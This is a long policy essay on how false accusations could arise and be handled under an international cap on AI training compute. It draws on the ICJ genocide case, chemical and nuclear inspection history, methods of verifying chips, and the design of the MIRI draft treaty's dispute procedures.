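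Ukraine asked the court to declare that there was no credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. It also asked the court to find that Russia had broken the convention by recognising two breakaway republics and using force on the basis of a false accusation.

Russia objected that no state may sue to prove its own innocence, which it called a "reverse compliance request". The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024) explains why the court disagreed. Russia argued that only the World Trade Organization accepts such requests, and the judges replied that trade rules gave them no guidance either way. Russia also said that Article IX of the Genocide Convention was not meant for them, but the article lets "any of the parties to the dispute" bring a case, including one about a state's responsibility for genocide.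 When Russia complained that the court would become a fact-finding body, the judges answered that establishing facts is part of their work. They also thought a declaration would have practical value because it would permanently settle the legal position between the two states.

The ruling may help fewer states than it seems to. The judges stressed the "particular circumstances" of the case, above all that Russia had gone to war with the stated aim of preventing genocide. The court might rule differently for a state that faces only a campaign of accusations.

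The court refused to hear the claims against Russia. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had made the charge in bad faith and used it as a pretext, this would not in itself violate the convention's duties to prevent and punish genocide. Whether the invasion was lawful depends on the UN Charter and other rules, and Article IX gives the court no power over those. In this case, the court can therefore clear Ukraine but cannot hold Russia responsible for lying, even if Russia did.

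#### The case in late 2026

On 5 December 2025 the court admitted eight Russian counter-claims against Ukraine by eleven votes to four, which will keep the case going into 2027, according to *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case* (Ruseishvili and Solomakha, 2026). Ukraine's written reply is due on 7 December 2026 and Russia's next filing a year later, so a judgment before 2028 looks very unlikely.

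Opinio Juris' *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia’s Counter-claims Admissibility Order* (2026) describes the order as transforming the case for the second time. Ukraine sued to clear its name, and the court could now also find it guilty. By admitting the counter-claims, the court only agreed to hear them, but Russia's foreign ministry announced that it had sided with Russia, and TASS said the judges had in effect recognised the validity of Moscow's arguments. The Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds and its partners argue that Russia has turned the counter-claims into a weapon.

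On the other hand, Russia now has to put its evidence of genocide before judges who can reject it, which it never had to do with the laboratory charge. UN monitors counted about 3,400 civilian deaths in total on both sides of the front line in the Donbas conflict between 2014 and 2021, so the court has real victims to consider. But to prove genocide, Russia will also have to show an intention to destroy a group. A judgment for Ukraine after a full hearing of Russia's case would be worth more than one Russia had not contested.

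Its practical effect is uncertain. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while the case continued, but Russia did not comply. In early November 2026 Ukraine's UN ambassador, Andrii Melnyk, was still asking the Security Council and the General Assembly to react to Russia's refusal to follow the court's rulings.

Most arms control treaties do not let a falsely accused state ask a court to clear it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no clause like Article IX of the Genocide Convention, so Ukraine could not have taken Russia's accusation about biological weapons laboratories to the International Court of Justice.

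### What a clean finding leaves open

Inspectors can clear the sites they visit, but how far this clears the state depends on where a guilty state would have hidden the work. In the earlier invented example, a free accusation raised the probability of cheating to 9.5%. Suppose inspectors visiting the named site would catch a violation there 80% of the time and would almost never report one at an innocent site. A clean visit then lowers the probability to about 2%. If half of all violators would have hidden the work elsewhere, the same visit lowers it only to about 6%.

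Iraq is the standard warning against clearing a state by checking only the material it has declared. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared uranium at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and found it in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme elsewhere in the complex. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, member states drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors look beyond declared material. It gives them "complementary access", the right to visit other buildings at short notice and take samples, which the IAEA used at the Ukrainian sites in 2022.

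Syria is a more recent warning. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the Ghouta attack, and the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In late May 2026, the government that succeeded Bashar al-Assad announced that it had found weapons hidden from the inspectors, according to the Pandora Report. They included ingredients for sarin, more than 50 bombs of the type dropped on Khan Sheikhoun in 2017 and more than 20 rockets of the type fired at Ghouta. The new government has its own reasons to expose the old one, but the announcement fits what the inspectors had been saying for years.

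The OPCW had never cleared Syria. It kept its list of unresolved questions open year after year, although Syria and Russia complained that it was being unreasonable. An inspectorate's clearance carries weight partly because the inspectorate has refused to give one when the facts did not support it. The find counts against the idea that inspections catch everything, but it reflects fairly well on the OPCW's judgement.

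#### When the accuser or the accused rejects the inspectors

In October 2017 a joint UN and OPCW team concluded that Syria was responsible for the release of sarin at Khan Sheikhoun. Russia, Syria's ally, called the work unprofessional and in November ended the team's mandate by vetoing its renewal. In 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself name those responsible for chemical attacks, and Russia has since described the OPCW as a political tool of the West.

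Some of the criticism had a factual basis. After the OPCW reported on the 2018 attack at Douma, leaked documents showed that two former inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached its conclusions. The director general stood by the report, and in 2023 a separate OPCW team, set up to assign blame, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders. Russia was entitled to raise the staff disagreement, but it was a poor reason to dismiss the OPCW's other findings in Syria, and the weapons announced in 2026 make that dismissal look worse.

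Russia also targeted the OPCW in secret. In April 2018 Dutch security services caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then examining the Douma attack and the nerve agent used against the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Inspectors also faced physical danger in Syria, where gunmen attacked one of their convoys in 2014 and shots at a UN security team delayed their entry into Douma in 2018.

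The charge that UN inspectors in Iraq were spying did more damage, because part of it was true. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991. It relied on governments for most of its staff, much of its equipment, and the intelligence it needed to find anything. Iraq accused it of working for the CIA. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence had used the commission's presence and monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone, and some of the eavesdropping seems to have gone on without his knowledge.

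Iraq had obstructed and lied to the inspectors since 1991, long before there was any evidence of spying, so the spying charge doesn't explain its behaviour. But the charge gave other governments a respectable reason to agree that UNSCOM could not go back after it left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, so for almost four years no inspectors were in the country to check for chemical stocks. Iraq had destroyed those stocks in 1991, but during the inspectors' absence Western governments became sure that it still had them.

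## What could be falsely alleged under a cap on AI compute

Inspectors checking a compute cap would count AI chips, which are easier to track than Iraq's chemical stocks were. But a rival could always allege that the count had missed something, and an innocent state would find some of those allegations much harder to answer than others.

The difficulty depends partly on the level of the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two, so the strictest cap is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Under any of these caps, a rival could make five main charges.

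| Charge | Evidence that could exist | Who would hold it | What would look the same in an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden data centre | Satellite images, power records, accounts from builders or staff | Intelligence services, satellite firms, the local power company | A factory or an ordinary data centre |
| Undeclared chips | Sales and shipping records, serial numbers | Chip makers, dealers, customs offices | Chips that are in storage, broken, resold or counted twice |
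| A forbidden run at a permitted site | Logs, power readings, traffic between chips | The site's operator, and inspectors if there are any | Heavy use by customers, or many small experiments |
| A run split to stay under the limit | Logs from several sites, saved copies of the model | Several operators, perhaps in different countries | Separate projects, or further training of an older model |
| A model too capable for the cap | Test scores, price, speed, published methods | Everyone has the scores, but only the developer has the training records | Better algorithms, or learning from another model's answers |

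An accuser could invent a charge by starting from something real in the last column and adding only a false claim about its purpose, as Russia did with the laboratories in Ukraine. It could also fabricate a log, a photograph or a witness's story. Forgery is most likely to work when only the accuser has the original.

### Hidden data centres and undeclared chips

Researchers measure a data centre in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, released in 2022, that would do the same work. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so the building needs cooling towers. A data centre with that many chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, and its towers would look out of place on a building that size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3% of smaller US commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of those above 18,500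 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

One program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could also escape notice if a state actively hid it.

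The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each cap. It assumes that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak.

| Chips at the hidden site | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

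A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need 79 years to break a cap of 10^27, and a government accused of having one could say so in its defense. Under a cap of 10^24, the same site would need only a month, and satellites could not show that it doesn't exist. A stricter cap therefore makes this accusation easier to believe and harder to refute.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company documents. These estimates can help refute a claim about a specific site. If a rival alleged that a named building held 100,000 H100s, the building would need about 100 megawatts of cooling. Photographs showing equipment for only 10 megawatts would count heavily against the claim, but wouldn't quite disprove it, since the operator might release heat into a river. The estimates can't show what a visible site is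 computing or rule out other sites. At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it had looked only for large sites. The method also works better in countries that publish permits and company filings, so outsiders could probably clear the United States of a false charge more easily than China.

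Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none left, while other monitors followed new chips from the factory. A chip could also help to prove its location by answering messages from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so the reliability of a suspicious location report depends on how well the key is protected.

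Tracking could settle most accusations about new chips, but it helps much less with chips that companies bought before any agreement. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An accuser could use that real gap to support a false claim about where the missing chips are.

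A charge of undeclared chips could also be true but trivial. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A typical server holds eight chips, so three linked servers would exceed that threshold. If a university forgot to declare them, a hostile government could describe the mistake as a secret programme.

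### Checking what a declared site computes

Photographs can't settle a charge that a declared site secretly carried out a forbidden run, because the same chips are used to train models, run experiments and answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

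The first layer is security features in the chips, which could allow only approved software to run and keep a record of the chip's work that nobody can alter. That record would give the most detailed evidence about a forbidden or split run, but both sides would have to trust the chip's designer. Many existing chips aren't secure enough and might need replacing.

The second layer uses devices to copy the data passing between chips, so that verifiers can compare the traffic with what the operator declared. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly send one another corrections to the model, while answering a customer requires much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent violations, for example by grouping chips into blocks of 128, with fast links inside each block and very slow links out of it. These blocks could serve customers but could not efficiently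 train a large model together. A government accused of splitting a run across several sites could then point to this physical obstacle, which is much better evidence than its own logs.

The third layer uses sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. They support compute accounting, in which an operator shows that its chips were busy with permitted work. The operator registers its chips and logs every job with the chip-hours it used, and the sensors give an independent estimate of how much computing took place. Verifiers pick some of the logged jobs, rerun parts of them on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They then subtract the confirmed work from the total and can clear the site if the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

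Verifiers can catch a false log by rerunning a small part of it. If 5% of the logged entries are fake, 60 entries chosen at random will include at least one fake about 95% of the time. But a rerun of an honest entry may not match the log exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Before starting, verifiers would need to agree on how large a mismatch is normal, or an accuser could present rounding errors as evidence of fraud.

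The subtraction works well only when the cap is high compared with the site's capacity. A site with 20,000 H100-equivalents performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year at the rate assumed above. Verifiers must account for at least 60% of that work to rule out a run above 10^26 operations, and at least 96% to rule out one above 10^25.

No one has shown that accounting can be that precise against a determined cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute so auditors can see how much goes into making models more capable. They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If the same margin applied to chip-hours under a cap, the site in the example would have 1.5 × 10^25 unexplained operations a year. That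 is too few to break a cap of 10^26 but enough to break one of 10^25. Ten such sites would together have 1.5 × 10^26, so a rival could still claim that they had split a run that broke the higher cap.

The other three layers, whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence, depend on people. They could produce evidence on any of the charges, and governments could use them soon because they need little new technology. Their reliability is less certain. A loyal team may keep a secret, and a witness may lie to hide a violation or to invent one, as the Iraqi defector did about mobile germ laboratories. Baker and colleagues also note that third parties find intelligence harder to verify, which is already a problem in the Lop Nur dispute.

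Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, but they expect states to be able to evade the chip and sensor layers until there is much more research. If governments agreed on a cap next year, they would have to judge most accusations from inspections, satellite images and testimony.

#### What counts towards the limit

Some disputes over which compute counts would arise even if everyone had the same data. Training now has several stages, including pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which it practises tasks and learns from its scores. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining used to take 90–99% of the compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for post-training and for synthetic data (training material that other models generate), and regulators often don't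 count that compute.

Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations and a developer uses 8 × 10^24 for pretraining, 4 × 10^24 for post-training and 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data. The developer is under the cap if only pretraining counts and 50% over it if everything does. An accuser could pick the second reading in good faith. A treaty that counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally would invite the same kind of argument, because many chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast.

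Whether a developer has split a run can also depend on how a run is defined. A developer might train a model almost to the cap, stop, and continue later under a new project name. But companies often update old models for ordinary reasons. To tell the two apart, verifiers would need each model's history and a rule for counting the parent model's compute toward the new model's total.

### How compute differs from biology

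Data centre inspectors would face part of the problem that the BWC has with laboratories, because the same chips may be used for a chatbot or for a forbidden training run.

A compute cap limits a quantity, whereas the BWC's ban depends largely on purpose. If the limit is 10^25 operations, a run of 10^26 violates it even if the purpose was peaceful. Chips also don't multiply, whereas a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one tube within days. Russia's count of tubes in Odessa was therefore poor evidence of what Ukraine could produce. A state with 5,000 chips will still have 5,000 next month unless it buys more, and only a few firms can make them.

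Compute is harder to check in another respect, because a finished training run, unlike work with uranium, leaves no traces for inspectors to find. The operator can copy the resulting file abroad or delete it, and reuse the chips for other work. If no verifier kept logs or sensor readings at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened, however much access the accused state later grants.

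### A model that looks too good for the cap

The last charge can be made without satellites, spies or inspectors. A rival tests a new model, decides that nobody could have trained it within the cap, and offers the model as proof. Many people would find this persuasive, because for years the best models did come from the largest training runs.

The argument requires an estimate of how much compute a given level of ability takes, and that amount keeps falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on one scale to measure long-run progress, and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

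Suppose that a year into a cap of 10^25 operations, a state releases a model as good as one that took 10^26 operations before the cap. A rival using the sixfold rate would calculate that the new model took 1.7 × 10^25 and accuse the state of exceeding the cap by 70%. But *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold in a year. On that estimate, the new model took 1.7 × 10^24, a sixth of what the cap allows.

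A commenter on the essay objected that the higher rate depends on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers are widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. This objection is a good reason to doubt 60 as a general figure. But an accused state might be catching up with such a model, and the higher rate would then be the right one for its defence.

#### Anthropic's figures

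Recent evidence suggests that even well-informed outsiders can be wrong by more than the margin in this example. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published measurements of its models' progress. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer, and said outsiders usually overestimate the figure. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure by 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26.

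The next day, one of the outsiders, a LessWrong user called Vladimir Nesov, revised his estimate in the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. He had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format, and now thought it had taken about half as many chips. He believes several of these models are among those below 10^26. If so, a government that had relied on his earlier figure to enforce a cap of 10^26 would have accused a compliant developer of using three times the limit. He also noted that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest may have exceeded 10^26.

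Nesov's method shows how such errors arise. He estimates a model's size from the price of using it, an assumed profit margin and an assumption about how fully the company uses its chips. He then multiplies by a guess at how much text a model of that size learned from. If four assumptions in a chain like this are each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 16.

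Total spending is also a poor guide to the size of a training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per hour for one H100, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A company may spend the rest on serving customers and running thousands of small experiments. An accuser who cited a rival's large chip budget as proof of a large training run would be making the same mistake Russia made when it cited Pentagon funding.

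The user backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification. If dangerous models need less compute than people thought, smaller hidden sites become dangerous sooner. The disclosure helps an accused state because a strong model is now weaker evidence of a large training run. It also helps an accuser, who can say that a small hidden cluster would have been enough to train the model. The second effect is more serious for a treaty because satellites miss small clusters.

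#### Sudden jumps

An outsider may also mistake an ordinary release for a sudden jump in capability. Three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the company's version of an index that combines many tests. Its best public model scored 179.4. People who see only public models would see no progress for months and then a large jump.

Scores can also improve without more pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. 机器之心 reports that three successive Claude models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 model but a lower test score, 137 against 149. Most of the gain in these cases came after pretraining.

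*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI was under no cap, so the acceleration can't be a sign of cheating. But under a cap, an accuser might well present a similar curve as proof, even though either better methods or more compute could produce it.

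The Chinese developer DeepSeek has already faced a similar accusation. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. That comes to roughly 3 or 4 × 10^24 operations, far fewer than people expected for a model of that quality. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of the export controls.

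Others found the figure credible, including some with no reason to help DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, who runs the competing company Anthropic and supports the export controls, wrote in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. Much of the surprise came from comparing DeepSeek's final run with other companies' total spending. DeepSeek had said that its figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it may well have owned many more chips than it used for V3. Wang's claim about DeepSeek's chip stock and DeepSeek's claim about the run could therefore both have been true.

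#### What such a charge is worth

A surprisingly good model is still a reason to ask questions. Suppose that 60% of states that break the cap produce such a model, and so do 20% of those that keep to it. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise a 5% prior probability of a violation to about 14%. That is enough to ask for records but far from enough to announce a violation. The ratio falls as surprisingly good models become more common without cheating, and there have been many of these in 2026.

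The accused developer's best defence would be to show how it trained the model, but its methods may be its most valuable secret. A dishonest rival could gain by making a false charge that forced the developer to disclose them, even if everyone then believed the developer. Compute accounting could help if verifiers reran parts of the training on a trusted computer without passing the methods on. The accounting would have to be in place before the charge, because a developer that had kept no verified records could offer only its own word as evidence.

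### Charges that have already been made

There is no cap on AI compute yet, so none of the disputes so far has been an accusation of violating one. But three of them involve the same chips, the same evidence and the same two governments that such an accusation would.

#### Nvidia's H20 chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain, with supporting documents, alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It does not appear to have published any test that found a backdoor.

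Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors, and its security chief, David Reber, added that they have no kill switches or spyware and should never have them. He argued that a backdoor would help hackers as well as governments.

Some of the background was real. A bill introduced in the US Senate that May would have required location checks on exported AI chips. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American intelligence intercepting network equipment bound for foreign customers and adding surveillance tools. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor, but it gave a Chinese official reason to ask whether it did.

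The regulator may have had other motives, since China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and Washington had agreed only about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Those motives would be just as strong whether or not officials believed the charge. The regulator made its summons of Nvidia public, but it asked for an explanation and did not announce a finding, which fits a genuine inquiry. On this evidence, the charge was unproven and perhaps convenient, but nothing shows that officials made it up.

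Nvidia could not have proved its innocence either. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip and checking it against its published design among the problems that still need research. This would matter a great deal under a cap, because the first layer of verification would put monitoring functions inside chips designed mostly by American companies. China could reasonably ask what else those functions do, and a false accusation about them would be as hard to refute as the H20 charge.

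#### Chip smuggling

American charges of chip smuggling vary widely in how much evidence is public. The strongest have gone through the courts. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, including 400 A100s that got there. In December they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In cases like these, prosecutors name the chips, dates and companies, and the defendants can contest the charges.

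The charges against DeepSeek rest on much less public evidence. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that the company had obtained large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to avoid the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, but declined to say how the government got this information. The charge may be true, since the court cases show that smugglers do get chips into China, but outsiders can't test it.

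Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the rate assumed earlier, 140,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

Smuggled chips could lead to a false accusation that a state had broken the cap. A state could keep its training runs within the limit but leave these chips out of its declaration, because declaring them would expose its suppliers to American prosecution. If the United States found the chips, it would reasonably suspect a secret programme. It could then accuse the state of breaking the cap when the state had only failed to declare the chips.

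#### Copying models

The third dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, against the company's terms of use. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published it.

Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It linked the accounts to the three companies by their internet addresses, the details of their requests and information from other companies. An auditor could check these numbers against Anthropic's logs, but only Anthropic holds the logs.

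DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge when *Nature* published a paper on its R1 model in September 2025. It said that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This could explain why a model sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, but it would not explain thousands of fraudulent accounts, which concern a different company's models.

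Distillation would matter to a cap even if the treaty did not cover copying, because making a capable model this way takes little compute. A rival could treat the same strong model as proof of copying or as proof of a forbidden training run, and evidence of copying would weaken the charge of a forbidden run. The best defence for a state accused of breaking the cap might therefore be to admit that its developers had copied an American model.

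## How a compute agreement could withstand false charges

Negotiators can decide what happens after a government makes a false charge about a rival's AI training, though no treaty wording can prevent the charge. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 operations. Country A alleges that Country B has put 20,000 chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100, in an undeclared building outside a provincial city, and has been training a forbidden model on them for 60 days. Country B truthfully replies that the building is a cold store for meat, but no outsider yet knows that this is true.

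Several researchers have published drafts or outlines of a compute agreement. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above one agreed threshold, with new communication channels and protection for whistleblowers. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a review of such proposals that recommends compulsory audits above a threshold. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far beyond human ability. It has fifteen articles and borrows much of its disputes procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it is the best one to test against Country A's complaint. It sets a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in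 the example.

### What the complaint must contain

Under MIRI's draft, any party may raise a concern about another, and inspectors may visit a suspected site based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft doesn't define credible information or list what a complaint must include. Country A could therefore allege that there are secret chips somewhere in Country B's eastern provinces, and Country B would have nothing specific to disprove.

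A request for a chemical weapons inspection must be much more exact. The annex in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the accuser to name the rule in question, describe the suspected breach, and give the site's position, to the nearest second of latitude and longitude if possible. A second of latitude is about 30 metres. If inspectors find nothing prohibited at those coordinates, the accuser has made a specific error and can't claim that it meant a different place.

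A compute agreement could also require an accuser to state the number of chips, the date the run began and the operations performed so far, which could be checked against one another. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 20,000 chips perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, which is 41% of the limit. Country A's own figures would therefore support an accusation that Country B was hiding chips and planning to break the limit, but not that it had already broken it.

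Negotiators would also have to decide what kinds of evidence count. Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), a request for an inspection must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring network, technical information from a state's own systems, or both, so a defector's story is not enough. A similar rule would have kept the story of Iraq's mobile germ laboratories out of any formal request, but it would weaken a compute agreement, because people may be the only source of evidence about a small hidden site. Negotiators could compromise by accepting testimony only alongside one physical fact that others can check. In this case, 20,000 chips would draw about 20 megawatts, far more than a cold store needs, so Country A should be able to point to a power line or to heat from the site.

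A guilty state might also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so a complaint may have to name four buildings instead of one. Such a complaint is reasonable as long as Country A gives coordinates for each building.

The complaint should also fix the questions that inspectors will answer. For the cold store, they might be whether the building holds AI chips and how many, when the chips started work, whether they have trained a model, and whether any run has passed 10^26 operations. If Country A has another question later, it files another complaint. At the 2022 meeting on Ukraine's laboratories, the Russian delegation could keep raising new points because nothing limited the subject. MIRI's draft has no such list of questions, though it limits what inspectors pass on to information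 pertinent to the agreement.

Inspectors working from a closed list might find a violation that isn't on it. While looking for a training run, for example, they might find 3,000 undeclared chips that only answer customers' questions, which would break a different rule. They could hardly ignore the chips, but they should record them as a separate matter and still answer the questions on the list. Otherwise, Country A will present the discovery as proof of the training run it alleged.

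### A private question with a deadline

Under MIRI's draft, Country A first privately notifies Country B and the coalition's governing council of its concern. Country B must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. The test ban treaty allows 48 hours, which is short for a government but enough if it only has to say whether it set off a mining blast.

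MIRI's five-day deadline may be too short when the evidence belongs to a company. Regulations from the US Bureau of Industry and Security give American firms five working days to supply information when another state asks for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five working days usually span a full week, so a government could miss MIRI's deadline without hiding anything. States would need to change their domestic rules before the agreement took effect.

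If Country A is honestly mistaken, this step could end the matter. Country B would send electricity bills and photographs and offer a tour, and Country A would withdraw the charge. If Country A made the charge up, it has little reason to ask privately. No agreement can stop a government from making a charge publicly on the same day, but an agreement can keep a complaint from being processed until the accuser has asked privately and waited for the deadline, except in emergencies.

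The objection is that waiting helps a guilty state. The test ban treaty limits this advantage by having the inspectorate prepare the inspection while its head seeks an explanation from the accused state, which has 72 hours to reply. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a useful step between a letter and an inspection. If the accuser finds an answer inadequate, the Executive Council can have a group of experts examine all the available information and write a factual report. Such a group could compare Country A's satellite images with the cold store's electricity records and might settle the question without a site visit. MIRI's draft comes close to this, since its council can ask technical staff to gather documents and hold closed sessions.

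### Who sends the inspectors

In MIRI's draft, an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If one accuses the other, the accused can block any inspection and any finding that it broke the rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the Council may act as a neutral arbitrator. With only those two members, it could do that in disputes between other countries, but not in a dispute between the United States and China.

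Consensus protects smaller states well against false charges, because a great power would have to persuade its main rival before inspectors went anywhere. It protects guilty states equally well if they have an ally on the Council. If Country A is a member and falsely accuses Country B, it can also veto an inspection that B requests to clear its name, which the rule's drafters probably didn't intend.

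The two older treaties bar both sides of a dispute from voting on an inspection. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, while a nuclear test inspection needs a majority to start. A compute agreement with a wide membership could use both thresholds. Inspections should be hard to stop at a building that supposedly contains no AI chips, since a look inside a cold store does an innocent state little harm. The accuser should have to win a vote to inspect a declared data centre, where inspectors may interrupt work and come close to valuable secrets.

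MIRI argues for a small council on the grounds that the United States and China would not accept an agreement they didn't control. That may be right, but both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives neither a veto over an inspection of its own territory.

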